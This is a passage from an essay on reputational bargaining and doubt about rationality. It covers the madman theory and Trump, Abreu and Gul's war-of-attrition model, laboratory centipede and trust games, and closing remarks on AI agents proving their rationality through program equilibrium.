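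The harm in crises is less certain. Only about 14 of the 759 disputes began with a leader who had a strong reputation. The effect disappears when McManus averages reputations over five or ten years, as one would expect if the press became more hostile shortly before a clash. It also disappears when she keeps only disputes in which the side making the threat wanted to change the status quo, even though these are closest to the demands Ellsberg had in mind. She reported in a 2017 post for the London School of Economics, *Trump's foreign policy is unlikely to benefit from a Madman advantage*, that an early version of this part of the study gave the madman theory some support.

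The crisis data also have a selection problem, because they include only disputes that began. If a leader's reputation leads the weakest opponents to give way before he makes a military threat, those who remain will be unusually determined, and the reputation will look less useful than it is. McManus tried a model that allows for this selection and still found that a strong reputation makes resistance more likely. But a statistical adjustment cannot replace a record of the demands that opponents quietly accepted.

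The data also do not distinguish pretended madness from real madness. McManus points out in the same post that leaders who really are mad are likely to make strategic mistakes, which could hide a benefit from merely seeming mad. When she later left out 52 disputes that looked like blunders, the result for strong reputations barely changed. But her findings concern leaders whom others called mad, few of whom are known to have chosen that reputation.

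### Experiments on perceived madness

*Madman or Mad Genius?* (Schwartz 2023) avoids some of these problems by using five survey experiments, in which researchers randomly vary what people read about a leader or a crisis and compare their answers. Because of the random assignment, an existing conflict cannot have produced the leader's reputation. The experiments can also measure how a leader's own public reacts, which records of international disputes do not show.

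Schwartz finds that seeming mad gives a leader a limited advantage over foreign opponents but does the leader significant harm at home. His finding about foreign opponents supports the madman theory more clearly than most earlier research did, and he thinks that research underestimated the benefits abroad. He argues that the reaction at home can undermine those benefits.

The findings conflict with McManus's less than they first appear to. A survey about a single crisis can capture the extra credibility a threat gains when a leader seems irrational, but it is less likely to capture what happens over several years, as opponents arm themselves or decide to remove the leader. McManus's deterrence data cover more of those later consequences. Survey respondents also risk nothing by resisting or giving in, so the size of an advantage in an experiment is a weak guide to what a government would do.

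Appearing mad causes trouble at home mainly for leaders who depend on public support. The same behavior may hurt a dictator less, although he too needs officials and generals who trust his judgment. Democratic leaders therefore have a reason to appear mad only to foreign governments, as Nixon did in 1969, but secrecy makes the signal harder to notice and understand.

### Trump and the madman theory

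Commentators connect Donald Trump with the strategy more often than any other current leader, and he has encouraged this. McManus records that Trump said in 2016 that the United States needed to be unpredictable. In 2018 he joked that the risk of dealing with a madman was Kim Jong-un's problem, and the next year he claimed that an approach others had called crazy had brought North Korea to the negotiating table. McManus still considers it unclear how much of Trump's behavior is strategic and how much is spontaneous.

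His claim about North Korea combines the fact that the talks took place with questions about whether Trump meant to seem mad and whether Kim thought he was mad. The talks would support the madman theory only if Kim negotiated because he thought Trump was mad. Kim could also have had reasons unrelated to Trump's temperament, such as wanting the prestige of meeting an American president or feeling secure enough to negotiate once he had nuclear weapons.

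The same questions arise over the tariffs of Trump's second term, which his Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, described as a negotiating strategy. *The hidden costs of Trump's 'madman' approach to tariffs*, published by Responsible Statecraft, accepts that the madman theory could give the tariffs a strategic logic but predicts that they will probably fail because of a crucial flaw. Bessent's description does not establish that Trump planned to appear irrational. A concession from a trading partner would not establish it either, because a large economy can win concessions with tariffs that everyone considers rational.

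*Why Trump's Madman Act Doesn't Work*, from the MIT Center for International Studies, compares ordinary bargaining to a game of chicken, in which two drivers race toward each other and the first to swerve loses. The driver of the larger car has an advantage because she would suffer less in a crash. This works only if both drivers care about the damage, and a madman's supposed advantage is that he doesn't. So a leader weakens his madman act each time he withdraws a threat because carrying it out would hurt his own country, though he may still have an advantage if his country would suffer less than its opponent.

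An opinion piece in The Dispatch, also from Trump's second term, finds little sign that fear of him deters anyone abroad. It cites fighting between two nuclear powers, Chinese pressure on Taiwan, Houthi attacks on Israel and international shipping, and Israel's renewed offensive in Gaza. But it credits his reputation with discouraging migrants from trying to cross the border.

Neither half of this record is a good test. Other countries may fight each other without expecting an American president to punish them, however unstable they think he is. At the border, migrants could be responding to stricter enforcement, which would discourage them even if they thought the president was rational.

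## Whether the conflict disappears as the doubt shrinks

In Acharya and Grillo's short game, the chance of war is proportional to the doubt. But in a dispute where both sides can hold out, such as a strike or a siege, both lose something each day they wait, and in some cases their total loss stays the same however small the doubt becomes.

### A contest of waiting

The standard model is in Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation* (2000). Two sides, A and B, divide a prize worth 1. A demands a share a1 and B demands a share a2, and a1 + a2 is more than 1, so they can't both get what they demand. A is obstinate with prior probability z1, and B with prior probability z2. An obstinate side, like Myerson's insistent type, never accepts less than its demand. A rational side can mimic an obstinate one for as long as it likes, then give in and take what the other side's demand leaves. A share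 is worth less to each side the later it comes, with a discount rate of r1 for A and r2 for B.

Proposing a compromise does not give a rational side a third option, because it would reveal that the side is rational while it remained unsure about its opponent. It would then be like someone facing Myerson's insistent type, and would give in almost at once if offers could follow each other quickly. Softening a demand therefore amounts to giving in, and the bargaining becomes a war of attrition. Abreu and Gul prove that this holds whatever the rules about who makes offers when, as long as both sides can make them often.

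### How quickly each side gives in

A rational side cannot plan to give in on a date its opponent can predict, because the opponent would wait for that date. In equilibrium, the rational side gives in at a random time, with a rate that leaves the opponent indifferent between giving in now and waiting a little longer.

Let λ1 be the chance per day that A gives in, if it has not done so already. B can have 1 − a1 now, and a day's delay costs it r2(1 − a1). If A gives in during that day, B gets a2 instead of 1 − a1, a gain of a1 + a2 − 1. Waiting is worth exactly what it costs when λ1(a1 + a2 − 1) = r2(1 − a1). Writing i for either side and j for the other, the rate is

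λi = rj(1 − ai)/(a1 + a2 − 1).

The prior does not appear in this formula. It matters only for how long the contest can last. Because only rational types give in, each day of holding out makes it more likely that a side is obstinate, and the posterior grows exponentially at the rate λi. If side i does not give in at the start, the posterior reaches certainty at time

Ti = −ln(zi)/λi.

Both sides have to reach certainty at the same moment. If B became sure that A was obstinate while A still had doubts about B, a rational B would give in at once. A rational A would expect this and stop giving in shortly beforehand, which contradicts the steady rate of giving in. So when the formula gives two different times, the side with the later time must sometimes give in at the start. If it doesn't give in then, its reputation for obstinacy jumps by just enough for both sides to reach certainty together.

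### A loss that does not shrink

Suppose that A and B each demand $60 of $100, that both discount the future by 1 percent a day, and that each has a 1 percent chance of being obstinate. Each side then gives in at a rate of 0.01 × 0.4/0.2, or 2 percent a day. If neither has given in, each puts the chance that the other is obstinate at 7 percent after 100 days, 55 percent after 200 days, and 100 percent after 230 days. Abreu and Gul think this growth is why a slight initial doubt can have large effects.

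Neither side is weaker, so neither gives in at the start. A rational side is willing to give in at any time before day 230, including immediately. Giving in immediately would get it $40, so it expects only $40 from the whole contest. The two sides together expect $80, and delay destroys the other $20. The average dispute lasts about 25 days.

If the prior, z, falls from one in a hundred to one in a million, each side still gives in at a rate of 2 percent a day, the average delay is still about 25 days, and the loss is still a fifth of the prize. The longest possible standoff grows from 230 days to 691. The chance that the two sides never agree is z², which falls from one in ten thousand to one in a trillion, so almost all of the loss falls on pairs of rational sides that eventually settle.

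If the doubt were exactly zero, the usual prediction would instead be immediate agreement. In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 model, two equally patient sides who are sure of each other's rationality take turns making offers. The first offer is accepted, and it is a nearly even split if offers are frequent.

### Why the delay usually vanishes

Abreu and Gul nevertheless prove that delay disappears in most cases as both priors go to zero at the same rate. The exception is when r1/(1 − a1) equals r2/(1 − a2), which means both sides give in equally fast. Identical sides with identical demands always meet this condition.

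The reason is that a difference in speed matters more in a longer contest. If B demands $64 instead of $60, A gives in at 1.67 percent a day and B at 1.5 percent. With a 1 percent doubt, A would reach certainty after 276 days and B after 307, a gap of 31 days. With a doubt of one in a million, the gap is 92 days. B has to close the gap by sometimes giving in at the start, and must do so more often when the gap is wider. When the two rates are equal, there is no gap, so B doesn't have to give in at the start.

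The greedier side, B, gives in because its demand would leave A only $36, so A loses little by waiting for B to give in. B therefore needs to give in only slowly to keep A indifferent, so B's reputation also builds slowly. Impatience has a similar effect. If both sides demand $60 but B is less patient, B must sometimes give in at the start.

Earlier models seemed to conflict. The economist Shinsuke Kambe found that inefficiency disappears as the doubt shrinks, while Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel found that it persists. Abreu and Gul trace the second result to the assumption that the two sides are identical and can mimic only a limited set of obstinate types. When there are many types to mimic, rational sides choose nearly compatible demands, in proportion to their patience, so little remains in dispute. If no suitable type exists, the loss can remain. Sanktjohanser (2022), in *Optimally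 Stubborn*, gives the example of equally patient sides who can mimic only types demanding two fifths, three fifths or four fifths of the prize. Each side then expects two fifths, and a fifth of the prize is still wasted as the doubt approaches zero.

The theorem also depends on the order of two limits. Abreu and Gul first let the time between offers shrink to nothing, then let the doubt shrink, so the theorem does not cover negotiators who meet once a month and have almost no doubt about each other's rationality.

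### How slowly it can vanish

Exact equality between two sides is unlikely, but the exception can still matter because nearly equal sides can behave much like equal ones until the doubt is extremely small.

The formulas above give the probability Q that B, the greedier side, gives in at once. Let both priors be z. If B holds out, its posterior jumps to z/(1 − Q), which must equal z raised to the power λ2/λ1 for both sides to reach certainty together. When the two sides are equally patient, that power is (1 − a2)/(1 − a1), or 0.36/0.4 = 0.9 in the example. So Q = 1 − z^0.1, which is about 37 percent when the doubt is 1 percent and about 75 percent when it is one in a million. Even at one in a million, about a quarter of these disputes turn into a contest of waiting.

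The two rational sides together expect to lose (1 − Q)(a1 + a2 − 1) of the prize. The table gives this loss for three pairs of demands. The figures are calculated from the model, not from data on real bargaining.

| Demands on $100 | Loss if the doubt is 10% | Loss if it is 1% | Loss if it is one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 and $60 | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| $60 and $64 | $19 | $15 | $6 |
| $60 and $80 | $13 | $4 | 4 cents |

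Reducing the loss to a tenth requires a doubt ten billion times smaller in the middle row, but only a hundred times smaller in the bottom row. A large difference between the demands makes the outcome of a long contest so lopsided that the greedier side rarely starts one.

Unequal doubts about the two sides' rationality also shorten the contest. If both sides demand $60 but A is twice as likely as B to be obstinate, B gives in at once half the time and the expected loss is $10. The loss stays the same if both probabilities shrink but A's remains twice B's. If B's probability shrinks toward zero while A's does not, the conflict ends quickly, and Abreu and Gul find that A gets the most it could demand by imitating an obstinate type.

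### Without a shared forecast

In the models so far, each side can work out how often the other gives in. Wolitzky (2012), in *Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, assumes much less about what players know. Two players announce bargaining postures, which may change over time, and each may then become committed to its own. Each player knows that the other is rational but knows nothing about what the other expects. Wolitzky calculates the largest share that a player can guarantee itself through its choice of posture.

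A player's guaranteed share is 30 percent if its chance of becoming committed is one in ten and 13 percent if the chance is one in a thousand. Both figures fit the formula 1/(1 − ln z), where z is the chance of commitment, and the formula would give about 7 percent for one in a million. A player can secure far more than such a small chance might suggest, because even an opponent with odd expectations has to take some account of it.

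For two players in the same position, however, the guarantees add up to only $60 of the $100 when the chance is one in ten, and about $25 when it is one in a thousand. This limited knowledge does not ensure that the players will avoid wasting the rest. The guarantees are lower bounds, and the players may do much better. But the guarantees shrink along with the doubt, so they do not support the idea that a smaller doubt must bring a quicker settlement. Abreu and Gul's result also requires each side to forecast the other's conduct correctly.

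More layers of knowledge don't necessarily help. Wolitzky (2012), in *Supplement to "Reputational Bargaining With Minimal Knowledge of Rationality"*, extends the analysis to players who repeatedly rule out unreasonable strategies, each taking into account that the other does the same. The guaranteed share stays the same, as it does when players make frequent offers in separate rounds instead of in continuous time. The result changes only when both changes are made together, because repeated elimination in separate rounds is enough to solve the bargaining problem between players who cannot become committed.

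### Stubborn sides that choose their demands

In Abreu and Gul's model, nature assigns an obstinate side its demand. This fits an agent with instructions that nobody can change, like those Schelling described. It fits less well a political leader who chooses what to demand in public, knowing she will be unable to retreat. The latest version of Sanktjohanser's *Optimally Stubborn* (2025) cites Theresa May's "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations. May had a better idea than her counterparts of how much backing down would hurt her at home.

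In Sanktjohanser's model, a stubborn side chooses its opening demand but can never give in afterward. In her main example, each side has a 10 percent chance of being stubborn, and both types ask for either a third of the prize or four fifths. If the prize is $100, a rational side asks for $80 about 62 percent of the time. A side that asks for $80 and faces a demand for $33 gives in at once about 72 percent of the time, averaged over rational sides and stubborn ones, which never give in. If both ask for $80, neither gives in at the start, and a rational side expects $20. Overall, a rational side expects $37, compared with the $50 that each side would get from an immediate even split.

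A rational side cannot escape the conflict by asking for $50. Nobody expects that demand, so everyone takes it as proof that the side is rational. An opponent who has asked for $80 will then not give in. In the example, asking for $50 would bring in only about $34.

Conflict can persist however rare stubborn types become. If the two demands stay the same, a rational side's payoff approaches about $41 as the doubt vanishes, so the two sides together still lose almost a fifth of the prize. If the two possible demands are instead $5 and $96, each side ends up with about $6. Sanktjohanser proves that, once the doubt is small enough, any payoff from nothing to half the prize can arise in equilibrium. Immediate agreement on an even split is one of these equilibria, but there is no reason to expect it over the others just because the doubt is small.

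There are also equilibria in which the two types make different demands. The stubborn side then asks for less than the rational one, because it would lose more from a deadlock. A dispute that involves a stubborn side ends immediately, so delay occurs only when both sides are rational. Sanktjohanser notes that this delay depends on modeling the bargaining as a waiting contest. If rational sides could revise their demands, they might also settle at once.

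The long delays depend heavily on how people interpret an unexpected demand. Sanktjohanser finds that the delays disappear in the limit if there is also a small chance of a type that always asks for half, as in Abreu and Gul's model. They also disappear, at least where both types make the same demands, if everyone allows some chance that an unexpected demand comes from a stubborn side. Such an assumption seems reasonable when the prize is money, since some people do insist on equal shares. The equivalent of an equal share is harder to identify in a dispute over a border or a form of government.

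Whether delay vanishes along with the doubt also depends on when a side learns that it is stuck. In Kambe's model, a side learns this only after announcing its demand, so its opponent cannot infer its type from the demand. Delay then shrinks to zero as the doubt does, even though the sides choose their demands freely.

### Courts, deadlines and contracts

Real disputes often have another way to end, such as a lawsuit, an arbitrator's ruling or a war. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2023) adds an outside process of this kind to Abreu and Gul's model. The obstinate type has a justified claim, which an outside judge or a test of strength would confirm, and this type issues an ultimatum whenever it gets the chance. A rational type can bluff with an ultimatum, and its opponent then either gives in or lets the outside process decide.

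If only one side can issue ultimatums, agreement is again immediate in the limit, apart from a special case in which the rates exactly balance. But the power to issue ultimatums hurts the side that has it. Each day that A does not go to court is evidence that its claim is weak, which slows the growth of its reputation. In the example with demands of $60 and $64, B gives in when there is no court. If a justified A would get a chance to sue about once every 500 days, A gives in instead in the limit. With many possible demands and equal patience, A's share in the limit falls from $50 to $25 if such chances arrive at three times the rate at which the sides discount the future.

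These results apply when the doubt is very small. When A has a moderate reputation, the power to issue ultimatums can help A. Ekmekci and Zhang also find that the inefficiency can return if both sides can issue ultimatums often, even when justified claims are very rare. They report a related result by Alp Atakan and Ekmekci for markets in which bargainers can leave to look for another partner.

An outside option of fixed value can have the opposite effect. As Ekmekci and Zhang note, Compte and Jehiel showed in 2002 that reputation stops mattering if both sides have an alternative better than giving in. Suppose each side could get $45 elsewhere. A demand for $60 would leave the other side $40. An opponent convinced that the demand was final would therefore leave instead of conceding, so pretending to be obstinate would gain nothing.

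*Reputational Bargaining and Deadlines* (Fanning, 2016) shows how deadlines can encourage brinkmanship. Rational sides that do not know exactly when the deadline will come imitate obstinate ones and risk missing it, which helps to explain why so many deals are made at the last minute. With a deadline, if the obstinate types have fixed demands, the outcome no longer depends on which side is more patient as the doubt about whether each side is rational vanishes.

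All of these models assume that a settlement ends the dispute. Abreu and Pearce study sides that can harm each other while they bargain, as two countries might with their trade policies. If the sides can sign enforceable contracts, the outcome narrows to a single division of the gains as the doubt shrinks toward zero. Without such contracts, once both sides have revealed that they are rational, neither can guarantee the other a share, and the same futures are possible as if there had never been any doubt.

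### When a tiny doubt is harmless

A tiny doubt does little damage when the sides differ clearly in patience or in what they demand, when a moderate side might plausibly be obstinate too, and when both can rely on the settlement. It remains damaging between evenly matched sides with large demands, or where people treat every offer of compromise as a sign of weakness. Governments in a long rivalry may well be closer to the second case, since they are often similar in strength and cannot easily bind themselves to a deal.

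The doubt also may not be tiny. Abreu and Gul acknowledge that the probability of obstinate behavior is more than negligible in many settings. Sanktjohanser cites eBay data in which a significant share of negotiations end in disagreement after a delay. In the symmetric version of Abreu and Gul's model, where each side is obstinate with probability z, permanent disagreement has probability z². If 4 percent of disputes never ended, each side would have a 20 percent chance of being obstinate.

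In such cases, lower demands can reduce losses more than greater certainty can. If the two sides demand $60 and $64 and the doubt is 1 percent, they lose $15. Reducing the doubt to one in a million would cut the loss to $6, but lowering both demands to $52 would cut it to $4, even with the doubt still at 1 percent.

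## How people play against opponents who may be irrational

The losses in Abreu and Gul's model arise only if people doubt that others are rational, change their play because of that doubt, and exploit the same doubt in others. Economists have looked for all three in laboratory games. Because they set the payoffs, they can tell when a player gives up money for nothing, which is hard to establish about a government.

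### Relying on another person's self-interest

Economists usually assume that people maximize their own payoffs and rely on others to do the same. In *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?*, Beard and Beil (1994) tested the second assumption separately. In their game, player A either takes a safe payoff or leaves the decision to player B. Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn (2013) give the payoffs for one version in *Learning, Words and Actions*.

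| Outcome | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 9.75 | 3 |
| A relies on B, who chooses well | 10 | 5 |
| A relies on B, who chooses badly | 3 | 4.75 |

A sensible B chooses well, because B then gets 5 instead of 4.75. If A relies on B instead of playing safe, A gains only 0.25 when B chooses well but loses 6.75 when B chooses badly. A should therefore play safe if the chance of a bad choice is above 0.25/7, or about 3.6 percent.

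In this version, 66 percent of the players in A's role played safe. In other versions, with different payoffs, the share ranged from 20 to 80 percent. When A left the decision to B, B chose the option that paid B more 97.8 percent of the time across all versions. Beard and Beil conclude that apparently rational people are often unwilling to rely on the self-interest of others, even though nearly everyone acts on it.

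Even so, the distrust was not excessive in the version above, where all the bad choices occurred. B chose badly in 17 percent of the cases in which A relied on him, so relying on B earned A about 8.8 on average, less than the safe 9.75. Only a third of the As relied on B, so the 17 percent figure is based on fewer decisions than the 66 percent figure. But relying on B would earn more than the safe option only if the true rate of bad choices were below 3.6 percent.

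The attacked country in Acharya and Grillo's short game faces a similar choice. It has little to gain by trusting the other side to be rational, and much to lose. Beard and Beil's subjects chose the safe option when their possible gains and losses were comparable, even though the act they feared would have gained the other person nothing.

Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn ran the same version for ten rounds, with a new partner in each. They had both players choose at the same time, so they also learned what B would have done when A played safe. Bad choices were common among the Bs, and distrust was often justified. The design probably contributed to this, because a B who expects A to play safe gets 3 whatever he chooses and has little reason to take care. Envy could be part of the explanation, since B earns only half as much as A in the best outcome but more than A after a bad choice. Jacquemet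 and Zylbersztejn also tested a version with equal payoffs for the best outcome and found that dislike of inequality could not by itself explain the bad choices.

They also tested whether information about B reduces the doubt. In one treatment, B could send A a message before they chose. In theory, a promise to choose well means little, because B wants A to rely on him whatever he intends to do. In another treatment, A saw all of B's past choices. Both a promise and a good record made A more willing to rely on B, and both predicted B's choices fairly accurately. But neither treatment significantly raised the players' overall earnings, because the Bs went on choosing badly about as often as before.

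Experience alone led the As to rely on their partners more in later rounds, which produced more of the best outcomes but also more of the most costly failures. They had learned how Bs behave in general, which was little help in predicting the B they were facing.

### The centipede game

In a centipede game, the pot grows with each pass, and the player who stops the game takes the larger share. Levitt, List and Sadoff (2009) used a six-move version in *Checkmate*.

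| The game ends when | First mover gets | Second mover gets |
|---|---|---|
| The first mover stops at move 1 | $4 | $1 |
| The second mover stops at move 2 | $2 | $8 |
| The first mover stops at move 3 | $16 | $4 |
| The second mover stops at move 4 | $8 | $32 |
| The first mover stops at move 5 | $64 | $16 |
| The second mover stops at move 6 | $32 | $128 |
| Nobody stops | $256 | $64 |

By backward induction, the first mover should stop immediately, so the two players share $5 when they could have shared $320.

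McKelvey and Palfrey (1992), in *An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game*, found that people rarely take the money at the first move. Roughly 5 percent of their subjects did so, according to Levitt and colleagues. An account published by Caltech, where the games took place, reports that only one of the 138 subjects took the money at every opportunity. Most people passed on their first move and became more likely to take the money with each turn, so most games ended after one or two passes. Some games went the full four moves, and nine subjects passed even at the fourth, where passing could only cost them money.

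*On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment* (2015) repeated the experiment over ten rounds with anonymous partners before changing the rules step by step. Players moved toward immediate stopping somewhat faster than in the original.

Players may pass because some are generous and the rest imitate those who are. EconPort, a website on experimental economics, points out that selfish players who think others may be altruists have an incentive to pass too. Players may also pass by mistake, while experimenting or by pressing the wrong key.

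With the payoffs in the table, the first explanation requires only a small doubt. Compared with stopping, a player who passes gets half as much if the other player then stops, and can get four times as much if the other player also passes. Passing is therefore better whenever the chance that the other player will pass is greater than one in seven.

Suppose that each player has a small chance of being a generous type who always passes. At the fifth move, a rational first mover will pass only if she thinks there is at least a 1 in 7 chance that her opponent is generous. Earlier in the game, a smaller chance is enough, because a rational opponent may also pass in order to seem generous. As in the chain-store game, the threshold falls by a constant factor with each earlier turn, to 1 in 49 at the third move and 1 in 343, or about 0.3 percent, at the first. If the chance is 5 percent, no one stops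 before the fourth move, and 35 percent of games reach the fifth.

The players mimic another type, as they do in the models of war, but here this benefits both of them because that type is generous instead of aggressive. If they were certain of each other's rationality, which keeps the peace in the models of war, they would end up with $5.

### Chess players and students

People may pass because they enjoy cooperating, dislike wasting the rest of the pot or fail to reason backward, rather than because they doubt that their opponent is rational. A better test of the effect of doubt is to keep the game the same and change the opponent.

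Palacios-Huerta and Volij (2009), in *Field Centipedes*, had highly ranked chess players play the centipede game against each other, and 69 percent of them stopped at the first move. All 26 players who moved first and held the title of Grandmaster, the highest in chess, did so. They then matched chess players and students in different combinations in a laboratory, for ten games each. When students played each other, only 3 percent of games ended at the first move, according to Futility Closet's *The Centipede Game* (2013). An earlier version of *Field Centipedes* reports that this outcome was ten times as common when students played chess players, which would make it about 30 percent. Chess players stopped immediately less often against students than against each other.

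These laboratory results are the clearest evidence that doubt about an opponent's rationality changes how people play. Facing a chess player rather than a student changes what a player expects from the opponent, but not the player's own ability to reason backward. Palacios-Huerta and Volij conclude that a player's own rationality and his assessment of the opponent's matter more than altruism. Their evidence doesn't fully separate rationality from altruism, since students may have expected chess players to be less generous as well as more rational, or felt less generous toward them.

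Levitt and colleagues repeated the first experiment at two American chess tournaments in 2008, with 206 players, and got almost the opposite result.

| Players | Study | Stopped at the first move |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed subjects | McKelvey and Palfrey | About 5% |
| Students against students | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | 3% |
| Students against chess players | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | About 30% |
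| Chess players against chess players | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | 69% |
| Grandmasters against chess players | Palacios-Huerta and Volij | 26 of 26 |
| Chess players against chess players | Levitt and colleagues | 3.9% |
| Grandmasters against chess players | Levitt and colleagues | 0 of 16 |

In this second group, first movers who passed at the start earned $44.85 on average, compared with $4 for stopping. Of the players who reached the sixth move, 37 percent passed and gave up $64. Passing at the fifth move was therefore worth about $115 on average, compared with $64 for stopping. The calculation with a 5 percent doubt predicts that only 14 percent would pass at the sixth move, so more of these players were really generous, or careless, than such a small doubt would suggest.

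### Why the two groups of chess players differed

Levitt and colleagues tested whether their players could reason backward by having them also play a game called race to 100. Two players take turns adding a number from 1 to 9 to a running total, and whoever reaches 100 wins $10. A player who brings the total to 90 can always win, since the opponent can then reach only 91 to 99. The same is true of 80, 70 and so on down to 10, so the second mover can always win. This strategy works against any opponent, rational or not, so a player needs no beliefs about the other side to follow it.

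In 57 percent of the race games, a player found the solution at the first opportunity. Fifteen players made no mistakes in the race or in a harder version of it. In the centipede game, these fifteen had ten chances to stop at the first move and never did, and they stopped at only 17 percent of all their moves. The players who were worst at the race passed, rather than stopped, about as often. An inability to reason backward therefore does not explain why these chess players passed.

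Skill doesn't explain the gap between the two studies either, since both groups were skilled. Levitt and colleagues suggest that cooperation is common in tournament chess. Players sometimes agree to a draw before a game, or agree to split the prize money 60–40 between the winner and the loser. But the players in the other study presumably knew these customs too.

A second possibility is that the two groups knew different things about their opponents. Palacios-Huerta and Volij's players knew they were facing another chess player. Levitt and colleagues kept players anonymous and in separate rooms, and although the setting suggested that the opponent was a chess player, nobody confirmed it. If a doubt of 0.3 percent is enough to make a rational player pass, that uncertainty could matter a great deal. Yet one Grandmaster who had guessed that his opponent was a chess player passed anyway and reached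 the last move. He said he would stop against an enemy who would use the money to hurt him, but that this man was a friend he could trust.

Players' expectations may also have been self-fulfilling in each group. A first mover should stop if she thinks the next player has less than a one in seven chance of passing, and in Levitt's sample about nine in ten passed. Expecting cooperation was therefore correct in that group, though it might have been wrong in the other. This explanation would fit both sets of results, but it remains a guess because neither experiment measured players' expectations.

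The Grandmaster's remark is also a reason for caution in applying results from the centipede game to conflict. He considered whether his opponent wished him well, not whether his opponent was rational. Two governments in a dispute have less reason to assume goodwill, so they might pass much less often than these chess players even if they doubted each other's rationality just as much.

### Imitating the obstinate

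Neither game includes an opponent who would rather fight than compromise. Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) added such opponents to an experiment testing the model in Abreu and Gul's *Bargaining and Reputation*, in which two sides each wait for the other to give in. These obstinate types do not retreat from their demands, and they were included so that the ordinary subjects had someone to imitate.

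The subjects imitated the obstinate types by making the same demands. This is the most direct evidence that people exploit doubt about their rationality, because an ordinary player in this game has no other reason to copy a demand for more than he would accept.

Some subjects in the experiment also opened by demanding only what the obstinate types would leave them. If the obstinate type demands $60 of $100, for example, such a player starts by asking for $40, so the two demands are compatible and there is no dispute. A model with only aggressive types would miss these players, whom Embrey and colleagues call complementary types. Their presence makes imitating an obstinate type more attractive, because imitators do well against them.

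The results match the theory's qualitative predictions better than its quantitative ones. Subjects made aggressive demands more often and took longer to agree than the model predicts. These two findings may be linked, because in the model higher demands can lengthen a dispute without any extra stubbornness. In the earlier example, two demands for $60 lead to an average delay of about 25 days. If both sides demand $70, each has less to lose by waiting and gives in more slowly, so the average delay rises to about 67 days.

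Suspicion among the subjects is a less promising explanation for the long delays. They may well have thought that some of their fellow subjects were obstinate, in addition to the types the experimenters supplied. But in the model, two evenly matched sides give in at the same rate however strong the doubt is, so more suspicion would not make them wait longer. People may also hate to give in first, or enjoy seeing the other side do it, and the model leaves out both feelings.

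### Small stakes and short games

In all these games, the most a player could lose was a modest sum of money. Changing the payoffs in Beard and Beil's experiment moved the share of safe choices from 20 to 80 percent, which suggests that people become more cautious when they could lose much more from the other side's mistake than they could gain. In a crisis, caution might mean surrender, as it does in Acharya and Grillo's short game, or a first strike, as it does in Schelling's model. The experiments don't show which a frightened leader would choose, because the safe option in the laboratory does little harm to anyone.

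The games are also unfamiliar to the players, and small changes can affect the results. When Levitt and colleagues let players in the race to 100 add any number up to 10 instead of 9, the share of games solved at the first opportunity fell from 57 to 13 percent. The reasoning is the same, but the totals to aim for become 1, 12, 23 and so on, which are harder to notice than multiples of ten. If expert chess players cannot apply a method from one simple game to a nearly identical one, their behavior in either is a weak guide to how they would act in a real negotiation.

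Short games leave out most of what real opponents learn about each other. A leader who has dealt with a rival for ten years has seen that rival under pressure, while most of these subjects met each partner once. Jacquemet and Zylbersztejn came closest to such a relationship in a treatment that showed people their partners' past choices, which helped them tell whom they could rely on. But they saw at most nine earlier decisions, all in the same game. A rival's conduct in past disputes is a less certain guide, since the stakes and the available choices differ each time.

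Embrey and colleagues think their results are most useful where the source of obstinate behavior is well established, as it was in their laboratory. A company bargaining with an agent who has fixed instructions may be in that position, but a government facing an unfamiliar leader usually is not, because it has to guess both how likely he is to be obstinate and what he would insist on.

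## Whether AI agents could prove their rationality to each other

A government facing an unfamiliar leader has to infer how he thinks from what he says and does. AI agents might instead be able to show each other their code, their reasoning or the commitments they have already made. If this proved them rational, it would remove the cause of much of the conflict described so far. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni (2022), in *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?*, ask when this hope is justified for AGIs, meaning AI systems at least as capable as people at most tasks. Clifton, in *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, suggests that such systems could, for example, let a counterpart inspect copies of them until it understood their commitments, or build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty.

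### Programs that read each other

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, imagined players who each submit a program to a shared computer, which runs all the programs and lets each read the others' text. Tennenholtz applied this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. A player who submits a different one faces defection and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to switch.

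The method extends to other games. Programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if all the others tried to hold its payoff down. In Acharya and Grillo's attack game, A can secure 2 by keeping the peace, and B can secure 1 by surrendering. Programs can therefore sustain peace, which gives A 2 and B 3, but they can also sustain extortion, in which A attacks and B surrenders, giving A 3 and B 1. A's program would respond to retaliation with total war, and B would believe the threat because it had read the program.

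The matching program also doesn't prove that anybody is rational. It doesn't weigh options, and is closer to a commitment type with a fixed plan to cooperate with its own copies. The other player can ignore the question of rationality because the program's text determines what it will do.

The original program is fragile, since a single extra space in one copy would make both defect. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, call such equilibria very brittle and study programs that run their opponents instead of comparing texts. Oesterheld (2018) had proposed a program of this kind in *Robust program equilibrium*. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise it does whatever the other program does against it. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one cooperates unconditionally, and each program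 back up the chain then copies that cooperation. If the small probability is 1 percent, the chain averages 100 steps. The program cooperates with any program that cooperates with it, however that program is written, and an unconditional defector can exploit it only 1 percent of the time.

### Disclosure on conditions

In these results, the players know everything about each other's payoffs. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) add private information in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, starting from Slantchev and Tarar's model of war. In the earlier example, A doesn't know how strong B is and offers it $15 of the $100. War is worth $65 to a strong B, which would win three times in four, so it fights instead of accepting.

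If B could prove its strength, A would offer $65 and there would be no war. A strong B would show its army, so A would take a refusal as a sign of weakness. Economists call this unraveling, because once the strongest type discloses, the next strongest has a reason to do so too, and so on until only the weakest type stays silent.

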